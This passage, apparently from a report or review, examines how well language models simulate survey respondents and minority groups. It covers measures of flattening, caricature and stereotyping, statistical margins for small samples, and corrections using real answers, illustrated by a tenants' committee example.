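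Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, apply the same kind of ratio to whole distributions. For each question, they average all the countries' answers and measure how far each country lies from that average, using the squared Jensen–Shannon distance. They do this for simulated and real respondents, then divide the simulated result by the real one. A score of 100 percent means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. They call a lower score flattening, by which they mean smaller differences between countries, not less disagreement within each one.

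One study ran four open-weight models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on six questions from the World Values Survey and a 50-item personality test. When the prompt gave only the country where a person was born and lives, the differences between simulated countries were 184 to 501 percent as large as the real ones. When the prompt described a detailed character, with randomly drawn beliefs and habits, they were only 14 to 59 percent as large. Yet the detailed characters came closest to the real answers, on the usual distance measure, in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. A committee that chose its delegate by that measure could therefore pick the one that erases most of the difference between its subgroups. The detailed characters' traits were drawn from a fixed list regardless of country, which may explain part of the loss.

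A second test shows why ordinary scores miss flattening. Chae and colleagues moved each country's real answers 20 percent of the way toward the average. This removed 38 percent of the differences between countries in the values survey but added only 0.5 percent as much error as a typical model produces.

Their score has its own weakness, because it stays the same if two countries swap places. The Korean simulation that made older people look the most opposed to penalties could therefore have passed. The tenants' ratio does reflect direction. It would be −1 if the delegate put pensioners at 2.5 and working-age members at 3.0.

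### Caricature in letters and speeches

A delegate also writes letters and makes speeches, which aren't ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced the first systematic test of caricature in such text. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, which together define a simulation.

To test a delegate that writes about damp for an 80-year-old, a tester would collect three sets of 100 comments. The first, called the default persona, contains comments about damp from "a person". The second, called the default topic, contains comments from an 80-year-old with no topic given. The third, the set under test, contains comments about damp from an 80-year-old.

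The tester then checks for individuation, meaning that the third set is recognizably different from the first. A simple program learns from 80 percent of the comments and tries to sort the rest into the two sets. If it does no better than guessing, the persona has made no visible difference, so there is no caricature to measure.

If the sets do differ, the tester measures exaggeration. A statistical test picks out the words that separate the first two sets, perhaps "mould" and "plaster" on one side and "grandchildren" and "my age" on the other. Another program turns the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the tester draws a line from the topic words to the persona words. Let $c$ be a set's average similarity to that direction. The score is

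$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c_{\text{persona and topic}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}{c_{\text{persona only}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the comments sound like anyone's comments about damp, and a score of 1 means they sound like those of an 80-year-old who has not been told the subject. If the similarities were 0.4 for the set under test, −0.2 for topic only and 0.6 for persona only, the score would be $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. The comments would then be mostly about old age and give the landlord little information about the damp.

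Cheng and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4 with 15 personas. In comments for an online forum, the most exaggerated personas were nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative. In interviews, they were nonbinary, Hispanic, 80-year-old, conservative and Middle Eastern. Asked about computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about identity as a nonbinary person and about the devices as "a person". Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than narrow ones, so the tenants' committee would do better to ask its delegate about the damp in one stairwell than about housing in general.

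Comments can score low on this test and still be stereotyped. GPT-4's comments as a woman included praise for a new vacuum cleaner, but its comments as women had some of the lowest scores. The test compares the model's output only with other output from the same model, so it can't show how often real women, or real 80-year-olds, bring up the same things.

*Shachi* (2025), a toolkit for simulating groups of AI agents, includes the test among its benchmark tasks. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, took its question further and asked what caricatured personas do once they interact. They turned answers from an American election survey into personas with lines such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of people and groups the persona loves or hates. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o-mini's personas exaggerated the difference between people's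 feelings for their own party and for the other by 15 points. When the team put 500 of them on a simulated social network, almost none followed anyone from the other party, whereas 21.5 percent of links among American state legislators on Twitter crossed party lines.

Michailidis and colleagues then removed the partisan lines in stages, but no version matched every benchmark. Without the love and hate lists, the feelings matched the survey, but the personas still attributed every virtue to their own party and every vice to the other. When the researchers also removed the party label and past vote, links across party lines came close to the real figures, but the difference in feelings became smaller than in the survey.

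One possible cause of caricature is that surveys ask people about subjects they seldom think about, and a persona prompt turns each answer into an instruction that applies to everything the delegate writes. A pensioner's delegate might mention the lift in every letter because she ticked "strongly agree" on a survey question about it, even if she hardly ever mentions it herself.

### Insiders' and outsiders' accounts

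Comparing a model with itself also can't show whether its picture of a group comes from members or outsiders. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared models' answers with those of group members answering as themselves and outsiders answering as they imagined a member would. The study counts a model's answers as misportrayal if they resemble the outsiders' answers more than the members'.

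The team recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They collected 100 written answers per group from each source. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open-weight models, all from 2023. Six measures of similarity across four models gave 24 comparisons per identity on the question of what it is like to belong to the group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people.

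Political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were closer to outsiders' answers than to group members' answers in 32 of them for nonbinary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and for Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. One model's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, began with the speaker being unable to see the border. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, personas made little difference and the team found no misportrayal.

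Wang and colleagues think the cause is the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. If they are right, larger models trained on the same kind of text will have the same fault, but testing four models from 2023 isn't enough to show whether that is true.

The study also found flattening in nearly every combination of model, identity and measure. In 100 answers to a question, the two GPT models typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale. When answering as nonbinary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while real participants used different pronouns from one another and disagreed about who counts as nonbinary.

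The tenants could copy this design with little effort. The committee would ask some pensioners to write a paragraph about the lift and some working-age members to write what they think a pensioner would say, then check which set the delegate's paragraphs resemble more.

### Answers that follow the profile too closely

Outsiders tend to assume that people with the same traits think alike. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Suchecki and Florès measured how far the answers of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, reflect the same assumption. They used 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave the models 31 facts about each person: country, nine life details such as age and income, and 21 personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as that person.

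The analysis rests on splitting the variance of the answers $Y$ into two parts, given a profile $X$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

The first part is the difference between the typical answers for different profiles. The second is the disagreement that remains among people who share a profile. Suchecki and Florès estimated the first part with a regression, a formula that predicts each answer from the 31 facts, and counted the rest as the second. In the table, 1 is the total variance of the real people's answers:

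| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the profile predicts | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Remaining variance | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the profile determines the models' answers far more than it determines people's. In Gemini's answers, most of the disagreement among people with the same profile has gone, and exaggerated differences between profiles have replaced it. A tester who looked only at the total would miss this, because Gemini's spread ratio would be about 0.93 (the square root of 0.87), which suggests little flattening. The delegate that sorted pensioners by sex is the extreme case, since it had the correct total but no disagreement among the women or among the men.

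The effect was largest on questions about authority and trust in other people. On whether children should learn obedience, the profile produced more than five times as much variance in both models' answers as in people's. Both models also gave a lot of weight to values that resembled the question. When GPT-5-mini rated someone's personal responsibility for the climate, the value "caring for nature" accounted for 62 percent of what the profile could predict, compared with 25 percent for real people, whose country mattered more. A pensioner's delegate might similarly give too much weight to a line in her interview about bad knees and ignore the fact that she lives on the ground floor.

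The models' answers also predicted the described person's real answers poorly, with correlations of 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The regression, trained on other people's real answers, reached 0.44 using the same 31 facts. This fits the Columbia mega-study, in which the twins answered more like demographic personas than like the people they copied.

Survey noise, such as carelessly ticked boxes, is unlikely to be the only reason people look less predictable than GPT-5-mini. It would have to account for more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer. A different prompt might weaken the effect, however, since the prompt used had the models role-play "a consumer", always listed the values last and contained no interview.

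In a further test, Suchecki and Florès hid the three most influential facts for each question from GPT-5-mini. The variance that the profile predicts fell by about half, but the answers did not become more varied to reflect the missing information. The share that went to the most common option rose from 45 to 55 percent, and the model relied more on some of the remaining facts. A delegate that knows little about a member may therefore sound as sure as one that knows a lot.

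### When the difference is real

A measure should also not penalise every difference between groups. The pensioners in the survey do want the lift more than working-age members, and a delegate that reports this is accurate. The delegate errs when it exaggerates the difference or applies it to someone who has said otherwise.

Psychologists have a name for a stereotype that inflates a true difference: it has a "kernel of truth". *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) tests models for this with a formula. If $m_A$ is the real average of one group and $m_B$ that of the group it is compared with, the prediction for the first group is

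$$(1+\gamma)\,m_A - \gamma\, m_B = m_A + \gamma\,(m_A - m_B).$$

When $\gamma$ is 0, the prediction is accurate. When it is positive, the model has exaggerated the real difference by $\gamma$ times its size. The tenants' delegate predicts 4.3 for pensioners, and $3.5 + 0.5\gamma = 4.3$ gives $\gamma = 1.6$. For working-age members it predicts 2.9, and $3.0 - 0.5\gamma = 2.9$ gives $\gamma = 0.2$, so almost all the exaggeration is in the prediction for pensioners.

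The formula requires real averages, as does any test that separates a true difference from an exaggerated one. Without them, a tester who sees a delegate give pensioners a higher score can judge it only by her own idea of pensioners.

Even a correct average can be unfair to individuals. A quarter of the pensioners answered 1 or 2 on the lift, so "pensioners want the lift" is wrong about them. The delegate can reasonably use the group's answer to guess a member's view only if it hasn't heard that member's own views. The clearest test of stereotyping therefore compares the delegate's accuracy for members who fit the pattern with its accuracy for those who don't, such as pensioners who told the interviewer they would rather have the cheap rent.

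*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) applied a related idea to 12 models that drew conclusions about their users. Of its 150 invented users, 50 fitted common stereotypes, 50 defied them and 50 did neither. The study classed 12.7 percent of the results for the first group as stereotyping, and 7.6 percent for the second. Evidence against a stereotype seems to have reduced the models' stereotyping but not eliminated it.

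### What a model encodes and what it uses

A delegate that misrepresents pensioners may lack information about them, or may fail to use the information it has. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, looked for this difference inside Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. He took 169 American groups, each defined by two traits, such as Democrats under 30. For each pair of groups, he measured how differently they answered Pew surveys and how far apart the model's internal signals for them were.

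In some places inside the model, the two sets of distances were fairly well correlated. After he corrected for searching more than 1,000 places, the correlation was about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party, or by education and income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for groups defined by race and religion. Three versions of a second model, from the Qwen family, showed a similar pattern.

This internal map had almost no effect on the model's answers. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt with another, the predicted answers changed by less than 2 percent of their total error. In one case, two age groups' actual answers differed by 11 points, but swapping one group for the other changed the prediction by only 1.7 points.

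This looks like the opposite of over-determination, in which the profile controls too much. Robbani gave a small, older model two demographic labels, while Suchecki and Florès gave newer assistants 31 facts, most of them about values. Both studies found that a model's response to a description can differ considerably from what the description implies about real people.

Robbani also tried to bypass the model's answers with a probe, a small program that predicts opinions from the model's internal signals. For groups defined by age and party, the probe's error was 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the model's own answers. Averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question did better, with an error of 0.13. The probe was also almost useless at ranking the groups on any single question. A committee that had surveyed its other members would therefore learn more about its pensioners from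 that survey than from probing this model.

### What reduces flattening, and what it costs

The easiest remedy to try is adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 1.4 on GPT-4, the answers became nonsensical but were still less varied than human answers on every measure except the number of unusual phrases. Kumagae and Kaneko found that adjusting the temperature changed the coverage gap by at most 0.033 and made the simulated people less like real ones.

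Asking the model the same questions again also does little to reproduce the variation among real people. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 profiles. The variation between runs was only 12 percent of the disagreement among real people that their profiles can't predict. It was also random, whereas a real person's differences from people with similar profiles are partly stable.

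Changing how the prompt describes a person has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, and the answers mostly moved closer to those of real group members but did not match them. Such names improved the answers less for white people, and they reveal little about age or disability, so using them would probably not help the pensioners. The team also tried personas with no demographic labels, built from details such as owning a cat called George. With most models, these produced the widest range of answers. That is useful for brainstorming, but the team did not check whether any group of people holds that range of views.

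Evidence conflicts on whether longer persona descriptions reduce flattening. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer personas became harder to tell apart, both inside the models and in how they behaved. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the distribution of personality scores closer to the human one. When Michailidis and colleagues made half their personas love soccer and half hate it, political polarization stayed the same. The content of the detail probably matters more than the amount. Adding randomly drawn habits erased most differences between countries, while adding the actual person's interview and survey answers restored more than half of the spread missing from demographic personas, though collecting those answers takes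 members' time.

Another option is to ask for the whole population's answers in a single prompt instead of simulating people one by one. *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of how people use websites, compared the two methods. Separate personas matched real people's clicks worse than the single prompt did in 96 percent of tasks, and their written answers were less varied. The single prompt also had serious weaknesses, and it doesn't allow members to be regrouped later, for example by floor.

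Kumagae and Kaneko tested several changes that require more computation. Showing the model all of its earlier answers as the same person, instead of up to three, narrowed the coverage gap for all six models on both surveys, but the total text to process then grows with the square of the number of questions. More step-by-step reasoning and larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also mostly narrowed the gap, but they pushed the simulated people toward the typical member. None of these changes outperformed the copula.

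The team also corrected the models' answers to match the real proportions on each question. This reduced the coverage gap on the values survey from 1.20–1.28 to 1.13–1.15, which is better than independent draws but still worse than the copula. The correction needs the real proportions for every group and question, which a committee can only get by asking its members.

A committee that has surveyed the pensioners could fit a copula to the results instead of using a language model for that part of the work. But a copula can only reproduce answers to questions in the survey. If the landlord makes an offer nobody had thought of, such as a stairlift in place of the lift, the committee has to use a language model's guess or ask the pensioners.

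## Are minorities represented worse, and how many people does it take to tell?

Small minorities are hard to reach in surveys, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that some scholars hope to simulate them for that reason. In several tests, models reproduced minorities' answers less accurately than majorities'. Other tests found little difference, or errors that fell on different groups from one question to the next. The results are hard to compare because most samples contain few members of any minority, so a few people's answers can make a model look more or less accurate than it is.

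### A ratio for comparing groups

Fidelity parity means that a model reproduces human answers equally well for different groups. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues tested for it in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (ICML 2026), a study of stereotypes that compared how 193 people and five open-source models rated 50 groups defined by combinations of traits. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively.

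The team's Fidelity Parity Ratio compares fidelity across subgroups, measuring it by the Wasserstein distance between human and model ratings. Equal fidelity gives a ratio of 1. For all five models, the ratio fell below four-fifths on disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status. That threshold comes from American anti-discrimination law, which compares acceptance rates. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) explains that a ratio under four-fifths counts as evidence of adverse impact, as when a landlord accepts 50 percent of male applicants and 38 percent of female ones, a ratio of 0.76.

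The threshold is harder to apply to distances. In the tenants' lift survey, the delegate's distance from the pensioners' real answers was 0.8 out of a possible 4. Suppose its distance from the working-age members' answers was 0.2. If the committee defines fidelity as 1 minus the distance's share of the maximum, the scores are 0.80 and 0.95, and their ratio of 0.84 passes. If it divides the smaller distance by the larger, the ratio is 0.25 and fails. *Synthia* (2025) avoids this choice with its Parity Gap, the largest subgroup distance minus the smallest, which is 0.6 here. The Parity Gap has no pass mark, so the committee would have to decide how large a gap it can accept.

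Khan and colleagues' result is only indirect evidence about delegates, because it concerns how people see these groups, while a delegate has to reproduce what a group's own members think.

### When naming the group makes the model worse

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested the second ability. They used 43,402 ratings by 971 people, who had judged how offensive, polite or intimate various texts were on a five-point scale. They then had 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, predict each group's ratings. If $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $K$ the number of points on the scale, the score is

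$$s = 1 - \frac{W}{K-1}.$$

The team computed $s$ for each group twice, once with the group named in the prompt and once without. The difference shows whether naming the group moved the model toward or away from its members.

When no group was named, the models' ratings were on average closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Naming the group improved base models' predictions for every group. In the assistants made from those models, it improved predictions for white people, men and people with a high-school or college education, but worsened them for Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. Predictions for Black raters worsened the most, by 0.033 on average and 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, they worsened by 0.087 on offensiveness, equivalent to moving about a third of the predicted ratings one point in the wrong direction.

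The next table shows why. It compares how far each group's real ratings were from the overall average with how far the prompt moved the assistants' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: model's shift | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: model's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
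| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Black raters found the texts more offensive than average, and the models overestimated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the models predicted that women would be more offended than average.

No minority was represented worse on politeness, but this was mostly luck. The models initially rated the texts as far too impolite, averaging 0.38 compared with people's 0.58, so almost any increase brought their ratings closer to every group's. Only 5 of the 11 group prompts moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed.

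Larger models matched people better overall but benefited no more than smaller ones from being told the group. The team did not test the strongest commercial models. It may help to have models reason about how a group's rating would differ from a baseline. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), this recovered some of the real differences between groups, while simply adding demographics to the prompt gave limited and inconsistent gains.

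### Caste, religion and region

Most of this evidence is American, and the groups that matter elsewhere are often different. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about weddings and other life events in India, then compared the characters' religions and castes with the census. The dominant groups made up a far larger share of the characters than of the population, and asking for diversity in the prompt had limited and inconsistent effects. The team describes the bias as winner-takes-all and thinks it is probably stronger than the bias in the training text.

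*Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) compared predicted and real survey answers for 384 people from each of several regions and religions. Accuracy was 67.6 percent for Europe and 66.5 percent for Latin America, but about 54 percent for the Middle East and South Asia. It was 66.0 percent for Roman Catholics and 55.1 percent for Muslims. Because every group was the same size, small samples can't explain these gaps. *SocioBench* (2025) also found lower accuracy for African respondents than for those in Europe, North America and Oceania.

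Accuracy differs within countries too. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) found that simulations of Singaporeans were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Christians are a minority in Singapore, so being in a minority does not by itself make a group hard to simulate. How much a group's members have written, and in which language, may matter more. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) discusses the argument that language technology handles the languages of dominant groups precisely but is much worse at expressing concepts specific to marginalized communities.

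### Where minorities do as well as others

Models sometimes represent older people, the minority in the tenants' association, well. On questions about the role of government and about social networks, SocioBench found that models predicted people over 55 more accurately than some younger groups, although accuracy was still only about 38 percent. In Chile, *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) found the closest match for people aged 45 to 59.

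*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reports nearly equal scores across groups. With Llama-2-13B, an old model, one similarity score ranged from 0.360 to 0.390 across six age groups and was 0.360 for Buddhists. However, the sample included only 27 Buddhists, too few to rule out a real difference.

Errors may also follow no steady pattern. In a 2025 study by Julien Boelaert and colleagues, the groups that models favored varied arbitrarily with the model and the topic. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) built on that study, covering four questions in five countries and including GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent commercial model. The team measured how different each pair of demographic groups' answers were in the real survey and in the simulated one, then correlated the two sets of differences. A correlation of 1 would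 mean that the same groups resembled each other in both.

The median correlation was 0.06, so the models' answers barely reflected how the groups differed, although their median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1. Giving every group the survey's overall answers was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 tests. Fine-tuning on Mexican survey data moved the models' average answers closer to Mexico's but did not improve their predictions of how groups of Mexicans differed. Training a delegate on the association's records could likewise bring its answers closer to the association's average without making it represent the pensioners any better.

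The most favorable evidence for models comes from *From Fallback to Frontline* by Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026). They had models estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, then compared the estimates with answers from at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

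This is a low bar, because a handful of people is a noisy sample. If a share $p$ of a group says yes, the average of $n$ random members' answers has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$. When opinion is evenly split, the average of three to five answers is typically off by 22 to 29 percentage points. A model can therefore be as accurate as a sample of several people and still be badly wrong. Surveying more people reduces the error, but asking the model again helps little.

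The advantage shrank for smaller groups. Amin and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B's error grew as groups became more specific. The error was also generally larger for less common groups, for example larger for Black Americans than for white Americans. People were significantly better than most models at predicting which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the models worse, because they began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would say.

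### Why 15 pensioners are too few

Suppose the committee draws a random sample of 100 tenants to check its delegate. A proportional sample contains 85 working-age members and 15 pensioners. The margin of error, the distance within which a sample's result falls from the true figure about 95 times in 100, is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If about half of the 15 pensioners in the sample support the lift, the margin of error is about 25 points. Support among all the pensioners could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent, so a delegate that predicted 30 or 70 percent would pass. With a sample of 60, the margin falls to about 13 points.

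This formula assumes a very large population, but there are only 150 pensioners, so asking 60 of them leaves 90 unknown. To allow for this, the committee multiplies the margin by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, where $N$ is the size of the group. This reduces the margins to about 24 points for 15 pensioners and 10 for 60.

Oversampling means deliberately including more of a small group than its share. If the committee can still ask only 100 people and 60 of them are pensioners, only 40 can be working-age members, and the margin of error for the whole association rises from about 10 points to 13. The committee must also weight the groups by their real sizes when it combines the answers. If 55 percent of the pensioners and 40 percent of the working-age members want the lift, 49 of the 100 people say yes, but the weighted result is $0.15 \times 55 + 0.85 \times 40$, or about 42 percent.

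Showing that the delegate is worse for pensioners takes even more people, because both groups' scores are uncertain. Suppose it predicts the right answer for 80 percent of working-age members and 70 percent of pensioners. If the committee asks 40 working-age members and 60 pensioners, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 90 people from each group, and even then the committee would detect a gap of that size only about half the time.

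### The noise floor

Two random samples of the same pensioners will give somewhat different answers, so even a perfect delegate won't match a sample exactly. The noise floor is the distance expected from chance alone. It is higher for smaller samples, which makes minorities look badly represented even when they aren't.

For example, suppose exactly half of each age group wants the lift and the delegate correctly says so. A tester who compares the delegate's answer with the proportional sample of 100 will find an average error of about 10 points for the pensioners and 4 for the working-age members. The delegate would seem more than twice as bad for pensioners even though it made no mistake. With 60 pensioners in the sample, the two errors would be about equal.

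The tester can measure how much distance chance alone produces by repeatedly drawing two separate samples of real pensioners, each the size of the test sample, and recording the distance between them. The tester can conclude that a delegate has failed only if its distance is clearly larger than these. Khan and colleagues calculated a baseline of about 0.32 from the human ratings alone, and the average distance between people and the models they tested was 1.5 to 2 times as large.

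Another approach is to compare the same number of raters from each group, so that noise affects every group equally. Each text in Occhipinti and colleagues' data had only about six ratings, and one of their examples uses just four men and four women. When they matched the number of raters, the gaps between groups shrank, but the assistants still came closest to white raters.

A third method checks whether the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups could be due to chance. Even if all groups are predicted equally well, one will come last by chance, and its score tends to be worse the more groups a tester compares. Park and colleagues therefore shuffled the group labels among their participants, which removes any real connection between group and accuracy, and measured the gaps that remained. On the personality test and the games played for money, most of the differences they had found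 between types of simulation were no larger than shuffling could produce.

### Correcting a model with a few real answers

The committee can also combine the delegate's predictions with a small number of real answers. This method, called prediction-powered inference, has the model predict everyone's answer, measures its error on the people who were actually asked, and subtracts that error from the total:

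$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \hat y_j\right).$$

Here $\hat y$ is a predicted answer, $y$ is a real one, $N$ is the number of people with predictions, and $n$ is the number who were asked. Suppose the model predicts 70 percent support for the lift among all 150 pensioners. Among the 60 the committee asked, it predicts 71 percent, but only 55 percent say yes. The prediction for those 60 is 16 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 150 is $70 + (55 - 71) = 54$ percent.

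The 60 answers alone would have given 55 percent. The model changed the result by only one point because it predicted slightly more support for the lift among these 60 than among pensioners in general. The correction works only if the committee chose the 60 at random. If the committee asked those who come to meetings, it would measure the model's error for that group rather than for pensioners in general.

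A model that is wrong about individuals can add noise to the estimate. Testers therefore multiply every prediction by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. A weight of 0 removes the predictions from the formula, and a weight of 1 gives the version above.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) tested this on three questions put to Americans: what they had eaten in the past day, whether they lived better than their parents had, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. It used GPT-4o mini and three small open-weight models. Without correction, the average error was between 35 and 86 percent of the true figure, depending on how the team prompted or trained the models. With 100 real answers and the best weight, it fell to between 3 and 5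 percent.

The estimates' precision came mostly from the 100 people's answers. The best weights for the models averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the models had little effect on the estimates. Adding them improved precision no more than collecting 14 percent more human answers would have, and usually much less. Giving the models full weight made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone. When the team divided 1,000 human answers between training a model and correcting it, the error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

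A correction for the whole population can also increase the error for a subgroup. On the diet question, correcting a fine-tuned model reduced the error for six of seven subgroups, including men, for whom it fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent. For women it rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. The same could happen to the tenants. If the delegate is right about working-age members and 16 points too high for pensioners, it is 2.4 points too high for the association. Subtracting 2.4 points from everyone leaves the pensioners' figure 13.6 points too high and makes the working-age figure 2.4 points too low. Krsteski and colleagues warn that sparse data can pull a minority's figures toward the majority pattern. Pensioners need their own correction, based on enough pensioners to make it reliable.

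### How many people can twins replace?

A corrected estimate is useful to a busy association if it lets the committee ask fewer people. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) say that twins have "statistical substitutability" for a question if a smaller human sample plus twins gives a valid estimate at least as precise as the full human sample would.

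What matters is whether twins can tell members apart. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. In an experiment, the team calculates it within each condition, so that twins get no credit for an effect that everyone shares. At best, twins reduce the variance of an estimate by $\rho^2$. To replace people, this has to make up for those who are missing:

$$\rho^2 > 1 - \frac{n}{N_0},$$

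where $N_0$ is the planned number of people and $n$ the number who answered. If the committee planned to interview 60 pensioners and reached 54, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the twins would need a correlation above 0.32.

The team checked 12 experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data, which used GPT-4.1-mini to run the twins. The highest correlation was 0.26 and the median was 0.03. In 500 simulated attempts per experiment at the original study sizes, the twins never made up for a missing tenth of the sample. Even with a correlation of 0.26, the twins would make 60 pensioners' answers only as informative as about 64 at most.

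Twins could reproduce an average effect and still fail this test. In one experiment, which described the same choice in two ways, people's answers shifted by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, but the correlation was 0.003. The twins' answers reflected the overall effect of the wording but did not show whom it affected more. Twins that were wrong on average could be more useful, because real answers can correct that error. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

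Those experiments had little to do with the twins' profiles, so the team tried an easier case, in which Democrats and Republicans rated each other and guessed how the other party saw them. Here the profiles included a directly relevant fact, party membership. GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation of the six models, at 0.22, and no model reduced variance by more than 6.9 percent. Newer models were closer to the real averages than older ones from the same company, but they weren't always better at telling people apart.

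Specialized training may reduce the need for real data further. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a fine-tuning method that learns how subgroups' answers differ and reportedly reduces the real data needed by 53 to 69 percent. But the fine-tuned models in Krsteski and colleagues' tests gained less than 2 percent in precision on average, so a committee shouldn't count on that large a reduction without testing the method on its own questions.

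Borrowing a correction from another association that has already tested the same delegate would take even less work. Wang and colleagues tried this by measuring six models' errors in one sample and applying the correction to another. For five of the models, the corrected figures moved closer to the first sample's real answers as the number of human answers grew. However, nobody had asked the second sample those questions, so the experiment could not show that the correction was right for them. The model's errors may differ between pensioners in a building with wide stairs and pensioners in one with steep stairs.

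### Smaller groups within the group

A delegate can be accurate for pensioners in general and wrong about women on the top floor who have trouble walking. Testing every such combination soon leaves few people in each group. If the 150 pensioners divide evenly by sex and across five floors, each of the ten groups contains 15 people. Dividing those groups again by whether someone has trouble walking leaves some with two or three.

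Researchers have the same problem with much larger samples. Occhipinti and colleagues had 971 raters, but their categories of gender, age, race and education make 144 combinations, or about seven raters each. They tested at most two traits at a time because narrower groups had too few raters. The effects of two traits did not simply add up, so testing "women" and "Black people" separately would not have given the right figure for Black women. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more demographic traits to a prompt can lower a model's agreement with people.

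The choice of categories also limits which failures a test can find. Occhipinti and colleagues removed groups with too little data, which left two genders and three races, so their test could not detect harm to anyone else. Amin and colleagues had to recruit 97 non-binary people because the data they started from covered only women and men. A test based on American racial categories would miss any problems with how a model treats caste in India.

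The tenants' committee has divided the members by age, probably because its list shows who is a pensioner. For decisions about the lift, the important division may be between people who can manage the stairs and people who can't, some of whom are young. Before it sees any results, the committee could ask members which differences matter to them and publish the categories, so that nobody can later drop a category because the delegate did badly in it.

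Testing small groups can compromise privacy. If the committee reports that all three pensioners on the ground floor oppose the lift, their neighbors learn how each one answered. Leaving out that result doesn't help if readers can subtract the other floors from the pensioners' total. Krsteski and colleagues add that survey answers often contain sensitive information, so processing them with a commercial company's model raises questions of consent. Someone who told an interviewer about her bad knees may not want that passed to an outside company, or to a landlord who decides whether to renew her lease.

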